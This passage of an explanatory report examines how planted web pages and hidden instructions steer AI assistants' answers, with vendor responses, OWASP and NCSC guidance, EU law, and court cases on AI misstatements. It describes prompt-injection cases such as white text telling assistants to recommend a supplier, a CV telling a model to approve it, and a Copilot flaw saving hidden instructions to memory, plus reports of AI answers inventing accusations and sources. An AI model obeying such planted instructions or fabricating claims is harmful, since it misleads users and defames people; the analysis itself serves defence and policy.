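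A Google spokesman said that the AI features in Search rely on ranking systems that the company has refined for years against tricks such as keyword stuffing (filling a page with popular search terms). He said that Gemini's filtering and other checks on data and model quality help to "prevent any large-scale gaming of our systems". OpenAI said that ChatGPT draws on its own search index, outside search technology such as Bing, and licensed data. It also said that it continually works to detect, disrupt and expose sources with low credibility or suspected links to covert influence campaigns.

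Both companies therefore accept some responsibility for what the search retrieves. Neither gave a figure for how much manipulation gets through, and their statements do not rule out the methods marketers use.

Evan Bailyn, who runs the marketing company First Page Sage, told the column's author that his firm places what he calls a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, most of which belong to its other clients. For example, the firm might describe a hot tub as the "highest-rated for sciatica" on several company blogs to make it the first answer for people with sciatica. Using ten blogs is hardly large-scale gaming, and the blogs belong to real businesses, so a filter for covert influence campaigns would be unlikely to remove them. Bailyn sells this service and gave no success rate.

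Bailyn also said his firm had been unable to stop ChatGPT from saying that a client was based in China, because major news outlets had already reported the company's origins. His account fits the view that established coverage protects an answer, at least on a plain matter of fact. Nick Koudas, who co-wrote the home-internet study described earlier, told the column that a model is harder to sway on subjects it already has good information about.

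It is unclear how much Google's long experience with spam helps other vendors. According to court filings mentioned in the column, OpenAI buys copied Google results, so some of Google's filtering may carry over to ChatGPT. But few of the pages ChatGPT retrieved in the home-internet study ranked high on Google. For questions like the ones in that study, ChatGPT would depend mainly on its own defences or those of its other search suppliers.

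## The critics' view that it is a vulnerability, and who could fix it

Critics judge these cases by their effect on the reader. Someone outside the company has changed the answers she gets from its product, often without a visible sign, and she can't adjust the search that found the text. The company can, but it has told the researcher who reported the problem that the product works as intended.

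Readers can see the interference in some attacks but not in others. A reader could not have seen the white text in HiddenLayer's e-mail, and Slack AI cited only the developer's own channel even though an attacker's message had shaped the answer. The critics' case is weaker for ordinary web pages, because the answer usually links to the planted page, although the link doesn't show how little else the search found.

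Vendors also share some of their control over retrieval. OpenAI's API supports site lists, and Google's "preferred sources" feature lets people choose sites they favour. Google began extending that feature to its AI answers in May 2026, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. But only the vendor can change how its software ranks pages or how the model processes them.

### What the label decides

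A vendor that accepts that a report describes a vulnerability usually changes the product, publishes an advisory and obtains a number in the CVE catalogue. It may also pay the finder. Microsoft responded to CoSnitch, the flaw in its consumer Copilot, by changing its servers and publishing an advisory with a CVE number.

*The AI That Ratted Itself Out*, published on a United Nations University website, reports that the flaw let a link run an attacker's prompt in Copilot as soon as the page opened, with access to any Gmail, Drive or Calendar account the user had connected. A web page could also contain invisible instructions that Copilot saved to its memory when the user asked for a summary. These instructions survived password changes, sign-outs and a change of device, and the only reliable remedy was for the user to review and reset the memory. Few people will do that unless someone tells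 them about the problem, so a public notice can help in a way that a silent fix cannot.

Google closed HiddenLayer's ticket as intended behaviour, and the public account came from HiddenLayer. A company choosing an assistant for its staff would have had to find that account itself. The label does not always rule out a fix, since Slack patched its product days after calling the behaviour intended. But how a vendor classifies a report does affect the reward, because Microsoft pays for reports of some manipulated answers and nothing for what it classes as content issues.

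The label may also distort the statistics. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, drew on real incidents for the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the rest. Prompt injection came first overall, but it would have missed the top ten on the incident count alone.

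OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach a public database because "Teams fight injection hard", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and one database of AI harms, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents. If a vendor decides that an attack is not a vulnerability, it has no reason to enter the attack in a vulnerability database, which could also keep the count low. The published totals can't show how much each explanation contributes.

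### Answers to the vendors' arguments

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability that results from how developers design these systems. They put their own instructions and untrusted text into one prompt, then treat the reply as if a firm boundary separated them. His post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The system reads the right document, but the recruiter gets the candidate's own verdict instead of an assessment. The example makes it hard to accept vendors' claim that the product worked as intended.

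Another argument is that the attacker gains no access to anything. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. The comparison fits EchoLeak well, because Copilot could read company files that the sender of the e-mail could not. It fits a false answer about a supplement less well, since the attacker exploits only the reader's trust in the assistant. However, Microsoft's severity rules list manipulated output as a possible security impact, so at least one vendor does not require data theft for an attack to count as a security problem.

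Critics can object that treating a false answer as a quality problem, to be reported through the feedback button, relies on the wrong person. The parent who asks about Ulvexa will not report the answer, because she doesn't know it is false. A researcher who does know needs to report the method as well as the answer, because the method still works after one page is removed.

OWASP's data gives the critics some support. Practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in recorded incidents, which Invicti calls the widest gap in the list. But this category includes errors the model generated on its own, so the ranking does not show how much planted text contributes.

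The vendors also argue that no complete fix exists, and David C agrees. He contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Developers can prevent SQL injection by specifying in advance which part is data, but they can't do the same with a language model. He concludes that developers should make attacks less likely and less damaging, and that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is too high.

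OWASP gives similar advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." It wants builders to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. On this view, the lack of a cure is a reason to add more safeguards. But most of the recommended safeguards limit what the system can do after an attack, so, like Slack's patch, they do little against a false sentence.

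### A false web page is not a software defect

The vendors' argument is still strongest when the evidence is false. If a news item falsely reports that the CCR8 trial has stopped, the software repeats it just as it would repeat a true report, so the code contains no error.

A bug report normally includes what the program should have done instead. That is easy to state for the CV, where the model should not have followed the candidate's instructions. It is harder for the news item, because "the assistant should have known that the story was false" is not a specification an engineer could build from.

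A duty to remove every false claim would also make the reporting process a target for manipulation. The drug company could report its competitor's accurate page as planted, and the vendor would have to investigate the trial to find out who was lying. With enough such reports, the vendor's security team would spend its time settling commercial disputes.

Critics have a stronger case if they ask only that an assistant check whether the support for a claim comes from a single origin and tell the reader if it does, for example by noting that every page about Ulvexa belongs to its seller. An engineer could build this and measure how often it fails, though recognising a common origin is difficult when the seller uses several names. If the product lacked such a notice, that would be a defect in the ordinary sense if the vendor had promised one, and a missing feature otherwise.

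### Where security bodies put the duty

David C assigns most of the work to the people who build and run AI systems. He says developers need to know about prompt injection, and security teams have to treat it as a lasting risk that no product can remove. He wants ordinary code, not the model, to limit what a system can do. He also wants builders to mark outside text as data and keep enough records to notice failed attacks, since an attacker will probably need several tries.

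He warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, as Måløy did with Copilot.

David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, it should have no more rights than that person has. An assistant reading a stranger's e-mail could then use only the tools that its owner would let the stranger use.

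This advice applies both to OpenAI and to a company that builds a recruiting tool on its model. OWASP likewise addresses its list to developers, architects, security teams and heads of security. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says in OWASP's announcement that people securing AI systems have to assume the AI will sometimes be fooled and place enforceable controls around it. The project's sponsors include companies that sell such controls.

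The 2026 list covers planted content under several headings. Prompt injection ranks first, and data and model poisoning ranks fifth. According to Respan, the poisoning entry includes material a system retrieves as well as its training data. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the recommended remedies for it include grounding answers in authoritative, current sources. For an assistant that already searches, this helps only if someone decides which sources are authoritative.

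The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and a companion document on generative AI, NIST AI 600-1. According to Invicti, an appendix to OWASP's list maps all ten risks to both documents. The framework is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems, so NIST also spreads the work among several parties. The framework leaves vendors to decide which reports to accept as vulnerabilities.

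### Google's rule for publishers

The guidance from these three bodies is for people who build or run AI systems, while Google's search spam policies apply to the people who publish the pages. The policies define spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Search into featuring content prominently, and one of their examples is "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". An earlier definition mentioned only deceiving users and manipulating Search to rank highly.

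Google recorded the change on 15 May 2026 and called it a clarification that the policies "also apply" to AI answers, so in its view publishers already had to follow them there. Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google finds these sites with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers, and anyone can report one.

The rule applies whether or not planted content contains instructions. It covers white text on a white background, pages produced in bulk to manipulate rankings, and false business information that draws in users. Google also counts spam that others post on forums and in blog comments as a violation, while acknowledging that site owners are often unaware of it. A forum could therefore lose its place in search results because of posts its moderators missed.

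The rule applies only to Google Search, not to ChatGPT or Perplexity. It also depends on the publisher's purpose, which is hard to judge from a page. Google published a guide to optimising content for its AI features on the day it clarified the policy, and a company following that guide also hopes to influence AI answers. The penalty matters most to established sites, since someone who plants a claim on a throwaway site has little to lose.

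Promotional claims can still reach AI answers through press releases. *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes a writer who paid about US$80 for a press release that called their book on search optimisation "bestselling". Hundreds of sites carried it, including those of the Associated Press and the Globe and Mail. When Edward Sturm, a search consultant, looked for bestselling books on the subject, Google's AI Overview recommended this one and cited the copies of the release.

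Google has a separate policy against outside content that appears on a site mainly to benefit from the site's ranking, but it lists press-release services and syndicated news as acceptable. The wider ban on manipulating AI answers might still apply to the book's author, but only if Google decided that the release was more than ordinary publicity.

A Google spokesperson told Phan Nay that the company has "robust protections against common forms of manipulation" and described the work as a cat-and-mouse game. Sturm said that the threat of lawsuits or search engine blacklisting has kept marketers from spreading outright lies. If he is right, penalizing publishers has some effect, although the hot-dog ranking shows that it does not stop everyone.

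Ahmed Al-Rawi, who studies disinformation at Simon Fraser University in Canada, doubts that any system can keep manipulators out. He told Phan Nay that users should be critical and look for more credible sources. Someone who looked for such sources on the book would have found hundreds of sites, some well known, carrying the same text from its author.

### Four parties and what each can do

The case for shared duties is that each party has information or a control that the others lack. The table leaves out the person who planted the text, who is to blame in every case but does not want to prevent the manipulation.

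| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What that costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Search queries, retrieved pages and patterns across many users, but not whether a claim is true | Ranking, filters, how the model reads passages, how the answer presents its sources | Computing time and some lost good pages, though one change can protect every user |
| Deployer | Where company files came from, and its own business records | Which sites and files the assistant uses, who approves new files, what the assistant may do | Staff time, delays for genuine documents, fewer sources |
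| Site that hosts the content | Accounts, edits and complaints, but usually not the assistants' answers | Deleting posts, limiting new accounts, labelling advertising | Moderators' time, and barriers for honest newcomers |
| User | The answer, its links and her own knowledge of the subject | Whether to open the links, check elsewhere, clear the assistant's memory or act on the answer | A few minutes per question, which uses up much of the time the assistant saved |

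Users can do the least about this vulnerability. Moderators can remove a covert advertisement once they recognise it, but users gain little protection by phrasing their questions sceptically.

### A supplier recommendation

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI assistant to search its files, including supplier brochures. A buyer asks which firm to use for oak veneer, and the assistant recommends Corvane, a supplier invented for this example. Corvane's brochure falsely claims that an independent audit ranked it first for punctual delivery. It also contains white text telling AI assistants to recommend Corvane and mention no one else. According to *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* (Virji, 2026), hidden instructions like these already influence which suppliers assistants choose.

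The vendor could detect the white text when its software converts the brochure, if it checks before discarding the formatting. It could also mark the brochure as outside text and show the buyer that the recommendation comes from a document Corvane wrote, but it can't tell whether the audit took place.

The furniture maker, as deployer, knows who sent the brochure and has its own delivery records, which might show that Corvane was late with nine of its last 20 orders. It could store suppliers' files separately from its own, or require the assistant to check the delivery records before recommending a supplier. Under the rule that Willison and Bista discussed, an assistant that had read the brochure could not place an order. This would limit the damage, but the user would still see the bad recommendation.

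In this case the deployer also hosts the document. If Corvane had posted its claim on a trade forum instead, the forum's moderators could have removed it. The furniture maker could still have blocked the forum, but it would have lost the chance to check the file on arrival.

The buyer sees the recommendation and perhaps a link. If she opens the brochure, she can read about the audit but not the white text. She could ask Corvane for the audit report or call another customer.

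The time these checks take depends on where they happen. If the company receives 2,000 supplier files a year and spends five minutes on each, the work takes about 167 hours. If 40 buyers each get 200 recommendations a year and spend five minutes on each, it takes about 667 hours. The vendor would have to build its test for hidden text only once for all its customers.

If Corvane leaves out the white text but keeps the false claim, the vendor's test finds nothing, and five minutes with the brochure may not reveal that the audit never happened. The best protection is then the delivery records, which only the furniture maker has. The vendor could most easily have prevented the attack that used instructions, while the deployer is better placed to catch the false claim, even though the buyer gets the same recommendation in both cases.

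### Whether responsibility should follow control

Critics argue that whoever can prevent a harm with reasonable effort should have to do so, and for public web search this is usually the vendor. Vendors place responsibility with the person who published the falsehood or, in some rulings, with the user who chose to trust a source. The critics' principle has a practical advantage, since a vendor is easy to find and the author of a planted post may be anonymous. But control is a matter of degree, so the principle, applied strictly, would give the furniture maker much of the responsibility for the false audit and hold a vendor responsible only for what a workable safeguard could catch. The parties' contracts and how a court would rule are separate matters.

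The vendors' position would be hard to maintain if a change that only they can make stopped most planted claims without losing many good answers. Researchers could test this by planting harmless pages, as the NYU Abu Dhabi team did, and comparing the ordinary assistant with one that tells readers when a claim has a single origin. They would measure how many readers still believe the planted claim. If the notice cut that share to a few per cent, the lack of a perfect fix would be a weak reason not to add it.

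Critics would have reason to shift some of the duty elsewhere if vendors introduced such safeguards and most remaining errors came from plain claims that nobody could reject without outside facts. The same would be true if checks by deployers or moderators prevented more false answers for the same money. To find out, someone would have to sort a large sample of real false answers by cause: planted instructions, planted claims, honest mistakes on web pages, and the model's inventions. Vendors hold most of the logs needed for this and would have to publish the results or let outside researchers examine a sample.

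## What law and contracts say about responsibility

Google applied its own rules when it closed HiddenLayer's ticket as intended behaviour. A regulator would ask whether the product is secure, and a court would ask whether it was safe or whether the company took reasonable care. The vendor's intention matters little to any of these questions, but the law has other limits that leave many false answers uncovered.

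### The legal meaning of "vulnerability"

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition does not depend on the manufacturer's intention, so a feature that works as designed can still be a vulnerability.

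It is less clear whether the definition covers a false answer. The term "cyber threat" comes from a 2019 EU regulation, where it includes any potential action that could harm computer systems, their users or other people. The seller who publishes a page to mislead parents about Ulvexa could harm users, so on a literal reading the assistant's tendency to repeat that page is a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. But on the same reading, every search engine that lists a false page has a vulnerability, and a regulator may not want to apply the definition that broadly.

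The Act's security requirements suggest a narrower reading. They require a product to protect data, commands and settings against manipulation the user has not authorised. A web page that makes Copilot save an instruction to its memory manipulates stored data, and hidden text that redirects an assistant arguably manipulates its commands. A news item that falsely reports the end of the CCR8 trial does neither, because the assistant receives the page as its author published it. Like the vendors' bounty rules, the Act therefore seems to fit planted instructions better than false evidence.

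### Assistants that run in the cloud

Most assistants run on the vendor's servers, and the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers only some of these services. On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on which ones it covers. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects regulators to rely on it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026).

Under the guidance, an app that someone installs on a phone is a product, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains. A web application that people use only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of a product. The servers behind an installed app count as part of the product if they meet three conditions:

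- They process data at a distance.
- The app could not perform one of its functions without them.
- The manufacturer designed the server software, or someone did so under its responsibility.

The function doesn't have to be the app's main one, and the software can run on another company's infrastructure, according to SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice*.

ChatGPT's phone app appears to meet all three conditions, since it can't answer a question without OpenAI's servers. The ChatGPT website alone would probably not be a product, even though it may give the same answer. A search index that the vendor rents from another company is also a doubtful case, because the vendor didn't design it. A chatbot on a shop's ordinary website would usually fall outside the Act. Larger cloud providers have separate security duties under another EU law, Directive 2022/2555.

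### Reports due since September 2026

Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, including those in products already on the market. They report to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
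| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a remedy becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users, which a vendor that closes a ticket as intended behaviour has no reason to do.

A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. HiddenLayer's tests on Gemini would not qualify, because the researchers attacked their own accounts. The memory prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons come closer, because companies aimed them at real users, but they would qualify only if a regulator regarded those marketers as malicious. Even then, Microsoft would not have to report the prompts it described earlier in 2026, because under the guidance, as Addleshaw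 Goddard notes, the duty doesn't cover vulnerabilities that a manufacturer knew attackers were exploiting before 11 September.

A researcher who disagrees with a vendor's ruling can go to a CSIRT, because the Act lets anyone report a vulnerability voluntarily. If the report concerns active exploitation, the CSIRT must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. The vendor would then have to consider whether the evidence triggers the 24-hour deadline, regardless of what its bounty team told the researcher.

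### The main duties from December 2027

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must place products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". They must also fix vulnerabilities without delay, publish information about the ones they have fixed, and normally support a product for at least five years.

The European Union defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions. It set no minimum success rate, whereas OpenAI did for its safety bounty. Manufacturers must also document the vulnerabilities they learn about and any relevant information they receive from outsiders, so a ticket closed as intended behaviour would still be relevant to a regulator.

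Read literally, the requirement would keep most assistants with an installed app off the EU market, because prompt injection has no complete fix. The Act allows a milder reading, since the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment and applies only "where applicable". A manufacturer that considers a requirement inapplicable has to justify this in its technical documentation, which regulators can demand to see. A vendor could still argue that its product is supposed to repeat what it finds, but it would have to convince a regulator and not just reply to a researcher.

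### When a false answer causes injury

The Cyber Resilience Act is mainly for regulators. A person who wants compensation would look instead to the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. According to Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024), this includes AI systems and software as a service, so the directive can apply to an assistant that people use only in a browser.

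A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A vendor couldn't defend itself just by showing that its assistant worked as intended, because the intended design may be unsafe. Courts also have to consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could help a claimant.

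The type of loss is often the bigger obstacle. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses the property only for work, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. It doesn't cover financial loss alone. If a child becomes ill after taking Ulvexa, the family may have a claim, but a biotech company that makes a bad investment because of a false answer about CCR8 has none.

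A vendor would also cite a recital under which information is not a product and the rules should not apply to the content of files such as e-books. It would argue that the false answer about Ulvexa is information. The parent could reply that she is suing over the software that chose the seller's page and presented it as advice. Her reply is stronger if the page contained hidden instructions than if it only made a false claim.

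She may also struggle to prove what happened inside the assistant, especially if the answer has changed since. If proving her case is excessively difficult, a court may require her to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely, according to EUbusiness. If the product was defective, the seller's part in causing the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her.

### The AI Act and high-risk systems

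Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to describing planted content than the other two laws do. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. A manipulated answer can therefore matter under this rule even if no data leaks, and there is no exception based on the vendor's intention.

However, a system is high-risk only if it has certain uses, such as selecting job applicants or assessing credit, or is a safety component of certain regulated products. An assistant that answers general questions about supplements or restaurants is usually neither. David C's CV-scoring system probably is high-risk, and the candidate's hidden text is the kind of attack that Article 15 addresses. An employer that adapts a general assistant for this purpose could take on the provider's duties.

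These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. A high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and has a declaration showing the necessary level of protection. It must still meet the requirements on accuracy and robustness.

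### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts and tribunals have begun to decide who is responsible for an AI system's false statements. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to the law firm Lerners, the chatbot also linked to an Air Canada page that said the reduction was not available retroactively, but Moffatt did not open it. The airline later refused the refund.

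Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*. Rivers (2024) rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, finding that the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* puts the damages at C$650.88.

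The link did not protect Air Canada because, according to Business Law Today's summary of the ruling, a customer doesn't have to check one part of a company's website against another. This counts against the argument that users can always open an assistant's sources. But both the chatbot and the linked page belonged to Air Canada, which knew its own fare rules. A shop whose assistant repeats another party's web page could argue that it was less able to spot the error. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

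### Claims about Google's AI answers

The Munich Regional Court went further in 2026 and held Google responsible for an AI answer on the open web. Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" in searches for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond, and people who searched with that word got an AI Overview accusing the company of dubious business practices. According to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*, the AI Overview had confused the publishers with other companies.

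PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the AI Overview combined several sources in a structure none of them had. A search on 10 February 2026, after the publishers had formally warned Google, still returned a similar answer. Search engines have some protection in most countries when they only point to other sites, according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*, but the court treated the AI Overview as Google's own statement. It also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links.

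The court ordered Google to stop making the claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that Google said it would appeal. The order is a temporary injunction in a preliminary ruling, according to UTS (2026), so the law in Germany is not settled.

The Munich court's reasoning would not automatically cover planted content. Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026) points out that Google might have escaped liability if it had only shown a search result in which someone else accused the publishers. An AI Overview that accurately repeats a planted accusation and names its source falls between such a search result and the statement in the Munich case. The more the assistant rewrites the page as a general answer, the more closely its output resembles the Munich statement.

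Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. It says customers cancelled contracts because an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) reports that the company puts its losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that, according to the complaint, none of the pages Google cited contained the false claim. If so, the model introduced the error, and a wider search might not have prevented it.

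In a related suit over Google's chatbots, the activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 statements from August to October 2025 that accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, and says that Google's AI also invented sources for its claims. Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on 24 July 2026. At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts a complaint's factual claims as true and considers only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so the ruling does not establish that Google defamed him. Google assumed for this motion that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question.

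If Starbuck counts as a public figure, he must prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He says he had complained publicly since 2023 and that Google's legal department received two letters before the listed statements appeared. Such warnings could also matter in a case about planted content, because a vendor that had read a report about a specific false answer and closed it as intended behaviour would find it harder to deny knowing about it.

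Section 230, a US law, protects websites from many claims over what other people post. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why this protection does not cover content that an AI generates. Their argument is strongest when the AI invents an accusation. If an assistant quotes a planted page word for word, the vendor can more plausibly argue that the words are someone else's.

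None of these cases depends on planted content. Air Canada's chatbot misstated the company's own policy, the AI Overview in Munich mixed up different companies, and the two American complaints describe claims that Google's AI invented. The cases show that a company can be held responsible for what its AI tells people, but they do not settle what happens when the AI accurately repeats someone else's lie. Chegg and Penske Media's claims over AI Overviews, which a US judge dismissed on 30 September 2026, concerned competition law rather than false statements, according to The Business Times' *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews*.

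### Disclaimers and contracts

Companies can try to limit their responsibility by warning users or by writing limits into a contract. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract but did not give the tribunal the relevant terms. The tribunal therefore found that the airline had "not proven a contractual defence" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The case does not show whether well-drafted terms would have worked.

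Google told the Munich court that users know not to trust AI answers blindly. The court found that the AI Overview itself gave no sign of being unreliable. In Starbuck's case, Google also points to a disclaimer about the accuracy of its AI's answers, but it is too early in the suit to tell how much that will help. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person.

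Contracts matter more between the vendor and the deployer. Four kinds of clause can decide who bears the cost of a false answer:

- An accuracy clause may make the deployer responsible for checking what the assistant writes.
- A clause on third-party content may exclude responsibility for web pages that the assistant retrieves.
- An indemnity is a promise to cover certain claims by outsiders. One that covers only copyright claims is no help when a customer has followed bad advice.
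- A liability cap limits the total that one side can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous 12 months.

If the contract makes the deployer responsible for accuracy, the vendor can rule that an answer was intended behaviour without contradicting the terms. That ruling does not release the vendor from any promise it has made to protect the assistant against hidden instructions.

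### A travel permit that never arrives

Suppose a travel agency in the EU has an assistant on its website that uses a vendor's model and web search. A customer, Ines, asks how to get an entry permit for her holiday. Someone has planted web pages praising a sham permit service, and the assistant recommends it. Ines pays the service €150, receives nothing and cannot board her flight. She also loses the €1,850 she paid for the trip, so her total loss is €2,000.

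Her strongest case on the merits is against the person who ran the sham service, who took her money and caused the rest of the loss. But that person may have used a false name and may live abroad, so she may never recover anything.

The agency is easier to find. Ines could argue, as in Moffatt's case, that the agency offered the assistant to its customers and had to take reasonable care that the answers were accurate. The agency would reply that the false claim came from an outside page. She could answer that a travel business should know how entry permits work, and that it could have limited the assistant to government websites for such questions. The result would depend on national law and the agency's terms. Ines would also need a copy of the conversation, because the assistant may answer differently the next day.

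A claim against the vendor is harder. Ines probably has no contract with it, and the Product Liability Directive does not cover a purely financial loss. The Cyber Resilience Act probably does not apply to an assistant on an ordinary website, and the AI Act does not treat this assistant as high-risk. She would have to persuade a court that the vendor owed her a duty of care under national law. A closed ticket about the same attack could help show that the vendor knew of the danger, but it would not establish that duty.

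The agency might try to recover the cost from the vendor. If 40 customers each lose €2,000 and the agency has to compensate them all, it pays €80,000. If it pays the vendor €3,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, it can recover at most €3,000, or less than 4% of its loss. If the contract also makes the agency responsible for accuracy, it may recover nothing. Either way, the agency bears all or nearly all of the cost, although only the vendor can change how the model reads a planted page.

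The result could be different if the planted pages had recommended a worthless malaria medicine and Ines had fallen ill. The directive covers physical injury, so she could claim against the vendor as the manufacturer of the software, or possibly against the agency if it sold the assistant under its own name. The cap in their contract would not limit her claim. She would still have to show that the assistant was defective, and the vendor would argue that information, not a product, had harmed her.
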